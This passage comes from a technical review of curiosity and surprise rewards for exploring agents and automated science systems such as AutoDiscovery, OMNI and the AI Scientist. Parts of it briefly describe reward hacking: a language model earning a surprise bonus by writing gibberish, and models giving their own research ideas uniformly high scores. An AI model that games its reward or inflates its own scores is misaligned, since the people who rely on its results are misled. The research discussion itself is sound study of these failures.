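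RND worked well on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Agents trained on both RND's reward and the game's own score often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. But *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the random network needs careful initialization, and that the reward fades as the second network learns to generalize, which can leave the agent without a signal.

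RND's more basic weakness is noise that never repeats. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) contrasts a television that flips among a few preset images with one that shows an infinite series of new ones. RND can learn the preset images, but every frame of static is new to it. In effect, RND goes back to rewarding novelty instead of surprise, so it fails when there is an endless supply of worthless new things, as novelty search did in the open space outside the maze.

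### Rewarding improvement instead of error

Schmidhuber proposed a repair in 1991 as well, which was to reward the decrease in error. If $e(\theta)$ is the error of a model with parameters $\theta$, the learning-progress reward is

$$r_t=e(\theta_t)-e(\theta_{t+1})$$

where $\theta_{t+1}$ is the model after it has learned from the latest observation. An alternative is information gain, also called Bayesian surprise, which measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. If $p(\theta\mid h_t)$ describes what the agent believed about its environment before observing $s_t$, then

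$$r_t=\text{KL}\big(p(\theta\mid h_t,s_t)\,\Vert\,p(\theta\mid h_t)\big)$$

AutoDiscovery's reward for shifts in a language model's beliefs belongs to this family. Compression progress, Schmidhuber's later version, counts the bits needed to store everything the agent has seen:

$$r_t=\big[L(M_t)+L(D\mid M_t)\big]-\big[L(M_{t+1})+L(D\mid M_{t+1})\big]$$

$L(M)$ is the length of the model and $L(D\mid M)$ is the length of the data when described with the help of the model.

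For the coin, learning progress is the drop in the model's average error on tosses it has not yet seen. A model that starts with a forecast of 0.8 has an average error of 0.34. When its forecast reaches 0.6, the error is 0.26, so the agent has received a reward of 0.08. Only 0.01 more is available, because the error cannot fall below 0.25. The pattern gives a total reward of 0.25 and then no more, so the agent can leave both.

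### Why progress is hard to measure

The calculation used the average error over future tosses, which an exploring agent doesn't know. A simple substitute is to measure how much the error falls on the toss the model has just learned from. Suppose every update moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards the outcome. The new error on that toss is 0.9 times the old one, so the squared error falls by 19%. A forecast of 0.5 followed by heads becomes 0.55, and the squared error for that toss drops from 0.25 to 0.2025. This counts as progress, although the forecast for the next toss has got slightly worse. For this simple learner, the reward is 19% of the original prediction-error reward, so the agent gets stuck on the coin again. Shrinking the updates over time removes the false progress, but it also slows the model's response to real changes.

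Bhaskara and Wang demonstrated the damage in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In one half, each cell had a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, closely related to the patterns of neighbouring cells. In the other half, every pixel was randomly set to black or white, with equal probability, on each visit. The agent started at the edge of the noisy half and took 35,000 steps. The researchers then measured how well its model predicted the learnable half.

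| What the agent's reward was based on | Final error on the learnable half (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| RND applied to the pixels | 6.84 |
| RND applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus an estimated noise floor | 1.86 |

Rewarding prediction error worked very badly. Rewarding learning progress worked much better, but still did worse than moving at random. Random movement does well here because the agent can reach the learnable half unobstructed. The two RND results differ because positions repeat while static keeps changing, so RND succeeded only when someone had chosen an input that excluded the noise.

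Bhaskara and Wang's own method, in the last row, trains an extra network called a critic to estimate the error that will remain however long the model trains. For the coin, the critic would learn 0.25, so the reward would be 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Estimating how hard something is to predict is easier than predicting it. The critic came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps, long before the model had learned the patterns. These results come from one small grid and five runs per method, so they are weak evidence about richer environments.

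Hou and colleagues also use an extra network, which estimates the model's average error before its latest update. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a single-sample estimate of progress can be negative even when the agent has gained information. In the car task without noise, their method covered 77% of the regions, less than the 91% covered by a rival that rewards disagreement among several models. With noise, their method covered more than the rival, 67% compared with 61%.

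Averaging makes the estimates steadier, but researchers must choose what to average over. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *WorldLLM*, using a language model that predicted events in a text game, such as a seed growing when the player waters it. A separate, much smaller network explored the game to collect evidence, and a language model turned the evidence into written hypotheses that improved the predictions. The scores below 1 measure how much the hypotheses helped, with 0 meaning no help.

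For growing a plant, rewarding prediction error gave a score of 0.62, and random exploration gave 0.34. Rewarding the change in the model's accuracy on each individual event gave −0.07, which means the hypotheses made predictions slightly worse. The agent trained with that reward mostly walked onto objects. When Levy and colleagues grouped events into six types by hand and averaged the change within each type, the score rose to 0.42. Prediction error scored highest partly because complicated events had longer descriptions, which were harder for the language model to predict. They don't expect prediction error to increase with how complicated an event is in more complex environments.

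Information gain has a cleaner theory but is even harder to compute, because the agent has to keep beliefs about every way its environment might work. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether a sequence model that learns from examples in its input, without changing its weights, could supply the reward with little computation. They prove that in general no finite combination of such a model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of information gain. But the error of their proposed reward approaches zero as the series of experiments grows longer if the result of an action depends on unknown facts but not on the current state, as when a scientist starts each experiment with a fresh sample.

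### Learnable, but not worth learning

Even a perfect measure of progress doesn't measure importance. A printed table of a million random digits never changes, so a model with enough memory can learn it page by page, even though it can't predict a new random digit. An agent rewarded for learning progress would be rewarded for every page. Rewarding compression progress avoids this, because each memorized digit lengthens the model by about as much as it shortens the data.

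Compression progress still rewards an agent for learning facts that follow a simple rule but that nobody cares about. An agent could study one wallpaper after another and earn a reward each time it found the small motif that repeats across the roll. It would never run out of possible wallpapers. OMNI addresses this problem by asking a foundation model which learnable tasks people would find interesting. The measures in this section were meant to make such a judgment unnecessary.

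### Can an agent predict its own progress?

All of these rewards also arrive late, because an agent must learn before it can find out how much it has learned. For a research agent, that may take a month of experiments. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as expected future compression progress. They join a new object to everything the system already knows and ask how much the description of the whole shrinks as the system puts more effort into compressing it. Noise adds a description that doesn't shrink, while an object with an internal pattern adds one that does. The most interesting object also shortens the description of older material, as a physical law might when it explains many old measurements.

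Their main result concerns stagnation. Suppose a system has searched for models of its data up to a complexity of $t$ bits, and its last improvement came at $\hat{m}$ bits. For two standard assumptions about where data come from, the chance of any further improvement is roughly

$$2^{-(t-\hat{m})}$$

with a correction in the exponent that grows only with the logarithm of the data's length. Each extra bit of fruitless search about halves the chance. On this account an agent should drop the coin quickly, because its record of tosses never becomes compressible. The advice also departs from common practice. Many existing methods favour the task with the largest recent progress, whereas in this theory the size of the last improvement hardly matters and its recency matters a great deal.

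The theory does not yet provide a usable reward. Expected progress depends on the assumed source of the data. It is higher if a random program wrote the data than if a random process typed them directly, and close to zero if the source also favours fast programs. The mathematics converts complexity into computing times that no physical computer could reach, although Herrmann and Schmidhuber report the same trends in experiments on three simple computing systems. The rule also depends only on the curve of past progress, not on what the object is about. An agent working through wallpapers would always have had a recent success, so under this rule it would carry on.

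### Do language-model agents have this problem?

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that most language-model agents aren't curious enough to get stuck on noise. Raising the randomness of a model's outputs or searching over many outputs produces variety, but the agent isn't choosing actions to improve its predictions. The model's weights also stay fixed while it works. The researchers concede that its predictions can still improve as observations accumulate in its input, but the agent doesn't usually choose its next action based on the expected improvement.

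*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often fail to act on surprising information, even when it would solve their task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across a ready-made solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, agents saw documentation for a command that returned the complete solution in more than 90% of attempts but used it in fewer than 7%. Such agents may well ignore noise too, but that gives little reason to trust their choice of research questions.

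The problem could return when developers add surprise to the training reward. *CDE* (2025) gives a language model a bonus for answers that the model finds improbable. Gibberish is improbable, so the model could earn the bonus by writing it. *CDE* limits the bonus relative to the ordinary reward to discourage this. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies RND to the internal activations of small language models during training on mathematics problems. Both methods can rely on problems with checkable answers.

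None of these studies gives a language-model agent a source of pure noise and counts how often the agent returns to it. Amayuelas and colleagues propose tests that could be adapted for this. An agent would state a prediction before each action, and the tester would check whether it gets better at predicting results it hasn't seen and whether it prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions. Adding an action with random results would show whether the agent can tell noise from a pattern it can learn.

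## Can surprise at experimental results guide scientific discovery?

AutoDiscovery makes information gain practical to compute by asking a language model about one hypothesis at a time. A user supplies a dataset and a description of it, but no research question, and the system looks for hypotheses whose test results change the model's stated beliefs. Agarwal and colleagues preferred this to a reward for interestingness, which they consider too subjective to automate. They also cite Shi and Evans, who found that the improbability of a hypothesis often predicted its scientific impact.

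### From a hypothesis to a reward

One round of AutoDiscovery goes like this:

1. A language model plans an analysis of the dataset and writes a hypothesis that predicts the outcome.
2. The model reads the hypothesis without any results and answers "true" or "false". It does this $n$ times, with some randomness in its answers, and $k_{\text{prior}}$ is the number of "true" answers. With GPT-4o, $n$ was 30.
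3. Further calls to the model write Python code for the analysis, correct it if it fails and summarize the output.
4. The model reads the hypothesis together with the results and answers another $n$ times, which gives $k_{\text{post}}$.
5. The program converts both counts into beliefs and checks whether the shift earns a reward.

The belief concerns $\theta$, the probability that the data support the hypothesis. AutoDiscovery represents it by a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ has mean $a/(a+b)$ and gets narrower as $a+b$ grows. Starting from the flat curve $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, the program adds the "true" answers to $a$ and the "false" answers to $b$:

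$$P(\theta)=\text{Beta}(1+k_{\text{prior}},\ 1+n-k_{\text{prior}})$$

$$P(\theta\mid\text{result})=\text{Beta}(1+k_{\text{prior}}+k_{\text{post}},\ 1+2n-k_{\text{prior}}-k_{\text{post}})$$

The Bayesian surprise is the divergence between the two curves, $\text{KL}\big(P(\theta\mid\text{result})\,\Vert\,P(\theta)\big)$. A large divergence isn't enough for a reward, though. If $\mu_{\text{prior}}$ and $\mu_{\text{post}}$ are the means before and after the test, the result counts as a surprise only if

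$$(\mu_{\text{post}}-0.5)(\mu_{\text{prior}}-0.5)\le 0\quad\text{and}\quad\mu_{\text{post}}\ne\mu_{\text{prior}}$$

A result counts as a surprise only if the model's estimate crosses, reaches or leaves the midpoint. The reward is 1 for a surprise and 0 otherwise.

Suppose $n=10$ and the hypothesis is that patients who have knee surgery on a Friday go home two days sooner. Before the test, the model answers "true" twice, so its belief is $\text{Beta}(3,9)$, with a mean of 0.25. The code finds the gap, and the model then answers "true" nine times. The belief becomes $\text{Beta}(12,10)$, with a mean of about 0.55, and the agent earns 1. With only seven "true" answers, the mean would be about 0.45 and the agent would earn nothing. The divergence is 2.43 with nine "true" answers and 1.28 with seven, so the belief would shift a good deal even in the unrewarded case.

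For a model that starts below 0.5, the rule amounts to $k_{\text{prior}}+k_{\text{post}}\ge n$, which is hardest to satisfy when a result most contradicts the model's expectations. For example, a model that answered "true" zero times out of ten before the test would have to answer "true" all ten times afterwards.

The earlier answers are added back in because the updated belief the model states in step 4 may not reflect them. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan, to which GPT-4o initially gave a belief of 0.96. After GPT-4o read 25 statements for the hypothesis and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, as if it had started with no opinion. Adding the earlier answers back in gave 0.74. The weighting is still somewhat arbitrary, because $n$ answers after the test count as much as $n$ answers before it, whether the dataset has 80 rows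 or a million. A February 2026 revision added a setting for giving the evidence more or less weight.

### Choosing what to test next

AutoDiscovery decides which line of inquiry to extend by Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs. Each node of the tree is a tested hypothesis, and its children are follow-ups that the model wrote after reading the results along that branch. The search scores a node $H$ by

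$$\text{UCT}(H)=\frac{\sum_{h} S(h)}{N(H)}+C\sqrt{\frac{2\log N(H_{\text{parent}})}{N(H)}}$$

where the sum runs over $H$ and everything below it, $S$ is the 0-or-1 reward, $N$ counts visits and $C$ sets how much the search explores. The first term is the rate of surprises so far, and the second favours neglected branches.

Suppose a parent has had 12 visits. Ten went to branch A and produced four surprises, and two went to branch B and produced none. With $C=1$, A scores $0.40+0.70=1.10$ and B scores 1.58, so the search visits B next. If B still has no surprises after ten visits, A leads by 1.17 to 0.77 and gets the next visit. Another rule limits a node's number of children based on its visits. Below the limit, the model writes a new hypothesis. At the limit, the search moves down to the best-scoring child.

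This formula does not use the divergence itself, because the tree receives only a reward of 0 or 1. In the February revision, Agarwal and colleagues made the reward continuous because they had found that many hypotheses near the threshold carried useful information. They also replaced the divergence with the change in the mean, which is easier to interpret.

### Whom do the surprises surprise?

The original evaluation used 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. The baselines used the same model and reward but searched differently, for example by sampling every hypothesis independently or by always extending the best branch. AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more surprises than these baselines and came first on 17 of the 21 datasets. When o4-mini replaced GPT-4o, however, always extending the best branch worked equally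 well. These counts show that tree search collects the reward efficiently, but they can't show that the reward is worth maximising, because it is also the measure of success.

In the human study, three raters assessed each of more than 500 hypotheses from four datasets, and 67% of AutoDiscovery's surprises also surprised the raters. The figure was 11% when the search asked the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, and 21% when it looked for hypotheses the model called useful. So measuring shifts in a model's beliefs predicted human surprise far better than asking the model directly.

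Agarwal and colleagues call the raters domain experts, which overstates their expertise. They recruited people through Prolific, an online platform, and required a master's degree or doctorate in a broad field such as engineering or natural science, but not in the dataset's subject. The median rater spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. Familiarity with the dataset made little difference. The surprise rate was 64% among the least familiar raters and 62% among the most familiar.

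The study didn't test whether the findings were important, whether they held up in new data, or whether somebody had already published them. A hypothesis can briefly surprise an engineer without meeting any of these criteria. The closest measure of importance was a question about whether knowing the answer would be useful, and the average scores for all four kinds of search fell between 0.78 and 0.80.

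### Surprises that earlier results gave away

Step 2 of the original system has a flaw. The model is given earlier results when it writes a hypothesis, but not when it states its prior belief. Amayuelas and colleagues note that AutoDiscovery stores its results in the tree but does not update the model with them. Suppose the model rates it unlikely that early walking shortens a hospital stay, and the data show that it does. The same finding in women, or in patients over 70, can then count as another surprise, although anyone who had read the first result would expect it.

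In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses, with their results, before asking for its prior belief. They then counted a surprise when the belief after the test differed from this updated prior by at least 0.3. In runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, fixed beliefs produced an average of 85.1 surprises and updated beliefs produced 31.8 fewer, a net drop of about 37%. About 54% of the original surprises disappeared, but new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared, because earlier results sometimes shifted the prior in the wrong direction.

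Experts in neuroscience and social science also found this problem, but somewhat less often. They reviewed 50 hypotheses per field, each alongside the five most similar earlier findings. Among the hypotheses AutoDiscovery had counted as surprising, they judged that earlier findings would have been informative for 13 of 44 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

To fix this, Agarwal and colleagues rewarded only surprises that remained after the update, but the search found almost the same number of them as before. This is probably because the reward affected only which branch the system chose. The system then picked at random from a list of follow-ups it had already written, so it could still pick one that earlier results had settled.

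They therefore changed how the system picks:

- **Filtering** discards a candidate if showing the model earlier results moves its prior by more than 0.2, since the test would probably just confirm what those results imply.
- **A diversity rule** chooses, from what is left, the candidate whose text is least similar on average to its 25 nearest predecessors.
- **Early removal of duplicates** discards restatements during the search. The original system looked for them only at the end.

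Each rule catches something the others can miss. After a first test in an unexplored area, the exact opposite of the tested claim still lies far from most earlier hypotheses, so the diversity rule may favour it, but the filter removes it because the first result has already moved the model's belief. A restatement of an unsurprising finding moves no belief and can pass the filter, so the system must recognize it as a duplicate.

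With a budget of 500, the full method produced about 31% more surprises under updated beliefs than the original search, or roughly 41 more per run. Changing the original search only to remove duplicates early gave about half of that gain, and the full method beat this simpler version by 13%. The filter also uses the same updated beliefs that define success, and no experts rated what the new search found. The experiment shows that the system repeated itself less, which is useful, but we still don't know whether its discoveries were better.

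Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting with stronger or conflicting evidence. Replications revisit hypotheses in this way, so if an early result was wrong, the filter will tend to discard the follow-ups that could have exposed the error.

A research agent can also keep its beliefs outside the language model. *BayesEvolve* (Wu, Yu et al., 2026) fitted a statistical model to all earlier results and used its predictions to choose the next candidate. This worked better than giving the language model a memory of past trials. But the task was to minimize five mathematical test functions, and the system searched for low values rather than surprising results.

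### When the model simply didn't know

Updating a model's beliefs during a run doesn't fill the gaps in what it knew at the start. A result can surprise the model because scientists were wrong about it, or because the model never learned what scientists already know, and the reward is the same in both cases.

The original rule rewards even small changes in belief when the model starts out undecided. If the model answers "true" five times out of ten before the test and six times after, its mean belief moves from 0.50 to 0.55. Any departure from exactly 0.5 counts as a surprise, so the agent earns 1 for a divergence of only 0.13, while the move from 0.25 to 0.45 earned nothing for a divergence ten times as large. *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), from Ai2, which hosts the system, illustrates strong surprise with a belief about breast-cancer mutations that rose from 0.50 to 0.82, although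 at 0.50 the model had no expectation for the data to overturn.

The February revision lets the model answer "cannot comment", which separates ignorance from conflicting evidence, but the formulas then reward ignorance more than conflicting evidence. Suppose the model declines to comment all ten times, so its prior stays at $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, and nine of its ten answers after the test are "true". Its mean belief rises by 0.33. A model that started with evenly balanced evidence, at $\text{Beta}(6,6)$, would rise by only 0.18 after the same answers. A Bayesian should learn more from a test when it knows less, but using this to guide discovery steers the search towards whatever the model's training left out.

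The best-known discovery from AutoDiscovery shows how hard it is to tell the two cases apart. In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues ran it on breast-cancer records from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public dataset. The researchers judged none of the first 100 hypotheses clinically useful. An oncologist then spent about four hours commenting on 26 of them, and the system used the comments in a second run of 500 hypotheses. One of the largest upward shifts in belief in that run was for the claim that lobular tumours express two immune-checkpoint genes, *PDCD1* and *CD274*, more strongly than the more common ductal tumours do. Drugs that target the proteins these genes encode already treat some breast cancers, but several trials of such drugs have excluded lobular tumours.

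The researchers found the same difference in METABRIC, a separate European dataset, but it was small (a median of 5.54 against 5.48 for *PDCD1*). They also found more T cells carrying the *PDCD1* protein in 12 lobular tumours than in six samples of normal breast tissue. This supports the idea that immune cells are active in lobular tumours, but it doesn't test whether they are more active there than in ductal tumours. Ai2 (2026) reports that the partners are now extending AutoDiscovery to more cancer datasets.

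Du, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Invasive lobular and ductal breast carcinoma differ in immune response*, had already used the same two datasets to report higher expression of both genes in the most common molecular subtype of lobular tumours. They also suggested that some patients might respond to immunotherapy. GeekWire's *AI turns up a promising finding in cancer data* nevertheless presented the result as something researchers had overlooked for years. Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies pointed this way and describe their contribution as extending the finding to other subtypes and checking it in tissue. That may well be valuable, and it may help to get lobular patients into trials. But the model's surprise measured how far the result differed from the model's own expectations, which the 2018 paper had already contradicted.

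### When the analysis is wrong

The reward depends on what the model believes after reading the output, so a mistaken analysis earns as much as a sound one if the model accepts it. The code reports the Friday gap correctly but doesn't show that surgeons book healthier patients that day, so the model's belief crosses 0.5 and the search spends more of its budget on Fridays. A coding error can earn even more, for example if the program reads a column backwards and reverses the best-established relationship in the dataset. Random columns can also earn reward whenever a test picks up a chance pattern, as in the noisy-TV problem.

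A model that takes a negative result at face value may also abandon a true belief and be rewarded for it. In the original runs, more of the surprises moved the model from belief to disbelief than the other way. Some of those beliefs were presumably false, but a test on too little data can miss a real effect. One of the published sample analyses looked for an interaction between education and brain pathology in 80 donors and found none, but the software warned that its variables might be too closely related to separate their effects.

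Agarwal and colleagues reviewed 175 hypotheses from one dataset and judged about 98% of the experiments valid and faithfully coded. This makes gross errors less likely, but an experiment can follow its plan exactly and still be confounded by something the plan ignored, like the surgeons' booking habits. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that data-analysis agents are prone to this problem because they cannot intervene in the process that generated the data. It recommends using these agents to try to refute hypotheses instead of to build stories around positive results.

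The closest available test against known answers is *Searching for What Matters* (2026), which generated 15 artificial datasets with 351 planted causes. AutoDiscovery recovered 38% of the causes, and 21% of its distinct proposals were correct. The same language model without the ability to run code recovered 33%, with 18% of its proposals correct. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, recovered 39%, with 31% correct. The paper suggests that using surprise as a guide may have led AutoDiscovery to favour unexpected associations over valid but unsurprising causes.

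The test was strict, since a claim normally had to state the size of an effect to within 10%. AutoDiscovery's reward also doesn't depend on finding causes, and the test came from researchers with a rival system, HypAgent. HypAgent recovered 51% of the causes, and 47% of its proposals were correct. Like the follow-up to AutoDiscovery, it avoids rewarding earlier findings again, which it does by subtracting what they explain before it looks further. Its combined score for accuracy and coverage fell from 0.49 to 0.36 without this step, and to 0.15 without the step that works out the conditions of each effect and checks for confounders.

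## Can a language model stand in for human interest when an agent chooses what to do next?

AutoDiscovery's reward depends on a model's predictions, so it can't distinguish an important discovery from a trivial one that the model didn't predict. People regularly make that distinction without a formula, and the most direct way to use this ability is to let them choose what the agent does next.

### Breeding pictures by clicking on them

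*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website that did this with images. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each drawn by a small neural network, and clicked on the ones that appealed. The program then combined and randomly altered the networks behind those pictures to draw the next 15, using NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiments. A visitor who liked a result could publish it. Anyone else could then branch it, which means starting a new line of breeding from that picture while leaving the original unchanged.

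Visitors to Picbreeder didn't need a target. Kenneth Stanley, one of the inventors of novelty search, created the site with his students. In 2007 he was playing with it when an image of an alien turned into a race car, according to an article from SPE, an engineering society. Somebody who wanted a car from the start would have had little reason to select an alien. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley cite Picbreeder and novelty search as reasons to ask whether setting an objective has a hidden downside.

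The site's ratings give this argument some support. Secretan and colleagues counted a picture as top-rated if it had at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more, and 763 pictures qualified. A top-rated picture had 0.37 top-rated children on average, compared with 0.09 for all pictures, so breeding from popular pictures helped. But the same figure implies that about 63% of the top-rated pictures came from a parent that was not top-rated, and a site that kept only its most popular pictures would have lost those parents.

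This evidence that the stepping stones were unpopular is weaker than it looks, because the average picture received only 1.37 ratings. Many of the parent pictures may have missed the top category because few people rated them, not because people disliked them. The study also had no comparison group that bred pictures towards a fixed target.

Human attention limits the method. One person usually tires after 10 to 20 generations of breeding, but only 2% of the top-rated pictures took so few. Branching lets people share the work. The average published picture had 151 generations behind it, spread over about ten earlier sessions.

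Sharing the work requires willing people, though, and most visitors only looked. The ten most prolific users published over half of the top-rated pictures. In its first three years, the site collected about 155,000 selections and 7,500 published pictures. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that the total was almost 10,000 pictures after seven years, so publishing slowed from about 2,500 pictures a year to about 600. Even at the early rate of selections, collecting the nine million judgments in the DeepSeekMath example would take more than 170 years.

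### How OMNI chooses a task

OMNI, whose authors include Stanley and Lehman, replaces the visitors with a foundation model. Zhang and colleagues call this a model of interestingness, meaning a model that developers ask which tasks people would find interesting. It works alongside learning progress, because an interesting task may be far too hard:

1. The program tests the agent from time to time and keeps a running average of its success rate on each task, $p_{\text{recent}}$. It adjusts the rates for what random actions would achieve, so that lucky successes on easy tasks don't look like skill.
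2. It smooths that average again to get a slower one, $p_{\text{gradual}}$. A gap between the two means that performance has changed.
3. It computes learning progress as $|f(p_{\text{recent}})-f(p_{\text{gradual}})|$, where $f$ magnifies differences between low success rates. The absolute value means that a task the agent is forgetting also counts. Tasks with more progress get a higher sampling rate $s_i$.
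4. The foundation model reads a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well and the tasks to judge. It marks each of the latter as interesting or boring.
5. The program draws the next task with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{s_i\,m_i}{\sum_j s_j\,m_j}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one.

Suppose "collect seven pieces of wood" has a sampling weight of 0.3, "make a stone pickaxe" has 0.1, and no other task shows progress. Learning progress alone would give the stone pickaxe task 25% of the practice. If the model marks the wood task as boring, that task's weight falls to 0.0003 and the stone pickaxe task gets 99.7%. The model might rate "make a diamond pickaxe" as equally interesting, but that task gets almost no practice until the agent starts to make progress on it.

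This last feature has a drawback, because an agent close to its first success has the same success rate as one that has no chance. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an agent that already handles delicate objects may only need more attempts to learn to peel an egg. They suggest letting the foundation model judge learnability too, and report encouraging but preliminary results.

### Three test environments

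Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues treated 15 tasks from the game as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. BabyAI, which had 1,364 tasks, is a grid world with keys, balls, boxes and doors, where the agent follows up to five instructions in a row.

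The third environment, AI2-THOR, simulates a kitchen in 3D and has no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 proposed new tasks during training and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them.

One baseline sampled all tasks equally, and the other sampled them by learning progress alone. Each method had ten runs per environment, and the table gives medians. A task counted as learned once its success rate reached 20%, or 60% in the kitchen environment.

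| Measure | Equal sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, tasks learned out of 105 possible | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks learned out of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, average success on interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |
| BabyAI, tasks learned out of 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| BabyAI, average success on all tasks | 0.47% | 0.59% | 0.75% |
| Kitchen, tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

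In Crafter, learning progress accounts for most of the improvement over equal sampling, and the model's judgments of interestingness add substantially more. OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks than the method that kept practising them, presumably because an agent that can make tools and find materials can also do boring tasks such as collecting seven pieces of wood. In BabyAI, OMNI learned twice as many tasks as learning progress alone, but still fewer than 1% of the total.

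Zhang and colleagues also replaced the foundation model with an oracle that gave the intended answers about which tasks were interesting. The agent did almost equally well with either in Crafter and BabyAI. GPT-3, the model they used for Crafter, also handled boring tasks that were combinations of interesting ones or rewordings of them ("gather wood" for "collect wood").

The model recognized repetition well in these tests. The researchers themselves had decided that repeats, combinations and synonyms were boring, and few people would disagree. But none of the tests required the model to choose between two different skills of unequal value, which is the choice a research agent faces.

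The kitchen results are harder to interpret. OMNI prompted GPT-4 for tasks that were both interesting and learnable, and GPT-4's suggestions included picking up a knife and finding the coffee machine. The baselines used random sequences of up to ten conditions, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. Much of OMNI's lead of 13 tasks to 2 may therefore come from proposing easier tasks. A fairer baseline would have used GPT-4 to propose tasks that were learnable but dull.

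*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) goes further by having a foundation model write the environments in code. The system assesses interestingness when it proposes a task, and again once the environment is written, by comparing it with similar earlier ones. The agent trains only in environments that pass. This avoids the limits of a fixed simulator, but there is no longer an oracle, because nobody can list the interesting tasks in environments that don't exist yet.

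### Do models learn human interest from text?

OMNI assumes that foundation models have learned what people find interesting, because people write so much about what interests and bores them. The Crafter results support a modest version of this assumption, since GPT-3 had learned enough from text to treat collecting more wood as a poor next task for an agent that could already collect some.

The premise becomes doubtful when an agent uses judged interest to find stepping stones. People write mostly about things that have already turned out well. There must be far more text about race cars than about the vague shapes that might become race cars. A Picbreeder user could click on such a shape on a whim, without writing down why. A model trained on text may therefore be better at recognizing what people already admire than at guessing what they would want to explore next.

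It also matters whose interest the model has learned. Secretan and colleagues warn that systems which merge many users' preferences can produce mediocre results, because users want different things. Picbreeder let each user follow a separate branch, so a picture could survive if only one person liked it. Giving one foundation model a veto over every task is closer to merging preferences. An idea that one scientist in a hundred would pursue and the other 99 would find dull would probably get the multiplier of 0.001. How closely models and researchers agree is a separate empirical question.

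Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop pathologies once a system optimizes against it, for example if developers fine-tune a task generator to produce tasks the model rates as interesting. They propose updating the model with new human ratings as often as necessary, which would bring back some of the need for human attention.

### Research agents that grade their own ideas

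*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applied similar thinking to research. Its system proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. The model reads an archive of previous ideas before proposing another. The archive can include review scores from completed papers, so a model's review of one paper can influence the next idea. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the current system, and a version appeared in *Nature* in March 2026.

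In one mode, the system starts from code that a person provides, and the model rates each of its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The prompt includes an instruction to be "cautious and realistic". Yamada and colleagues published a list of 50 ideas about grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. Ideas 10 to 36 all score 9 for interestingness and 8 or 9 for novelty, while their feasibility scores range from 6 to 9.

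A score that is the same for every idea can't help anyone choose between them, and it would give GRPO no training signal. The list also contains near-repeats. Idea 19 is to raise the learning rate (which sets the size of each training update) at particular moments to look for critical periods in grokking. Idea 32 is much the same, but with more moments and more model sizes. Both received 9 for interestingness and 9 for novelty.

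In a separate check, the model searches the scientific literature for up to ten rounds, and the system discards ideas that overlap too much with existing work. The check rejected only one of those 27 ideas, which was about finding small subnetworks that can learn on their own. The model had given it 8 for novelty, the same score it gave six ideas that passed. Yamada and colleagues describe no comparable rule for discarding ideas based on the model's own scores, and write only that the system continues once "a promising idea is selected from the archive".

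The more open-ended mode starts without human-written code, and its format for ideas has no numerical scores. This mode produced the system's best-known success. The team submitted three papers to an ICLR workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, and one received an average review score of 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, partly by checking that the ideas suited the workshop and that the code worked. The result is therefore evidence about the system's ability to carry out and write up a project, but it does not support using self-assigned interestingness as a guide.

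Yamada and colleagues report that their automated reviewer rated papers higher when the system used newer models or more computation for experiments. Neither comparison varied how the system chose its ideas. *SciNets* (2026), which connects concepts across scientific papers, also has a model score its own hypotheses, and the average novelty score for each of six questions fell between 0.78 and 0.89. *SciNets* warns that such scores describe how the model evaluates its own output and are not objective measures of quality.

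### Co-Scientist's tournament

Asking a model to choose the better of two ideas keeps it from giving everything a 9. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* includes such a comparison among its prompts, along with a prompt that tells the model to give explicit low scores to poor ideas. Co-Scientist centres its search on comparisons.

In the standard version of Elo ratings, hypothesis $A$ with rating $R_A$ should beat $B$ with probability

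$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

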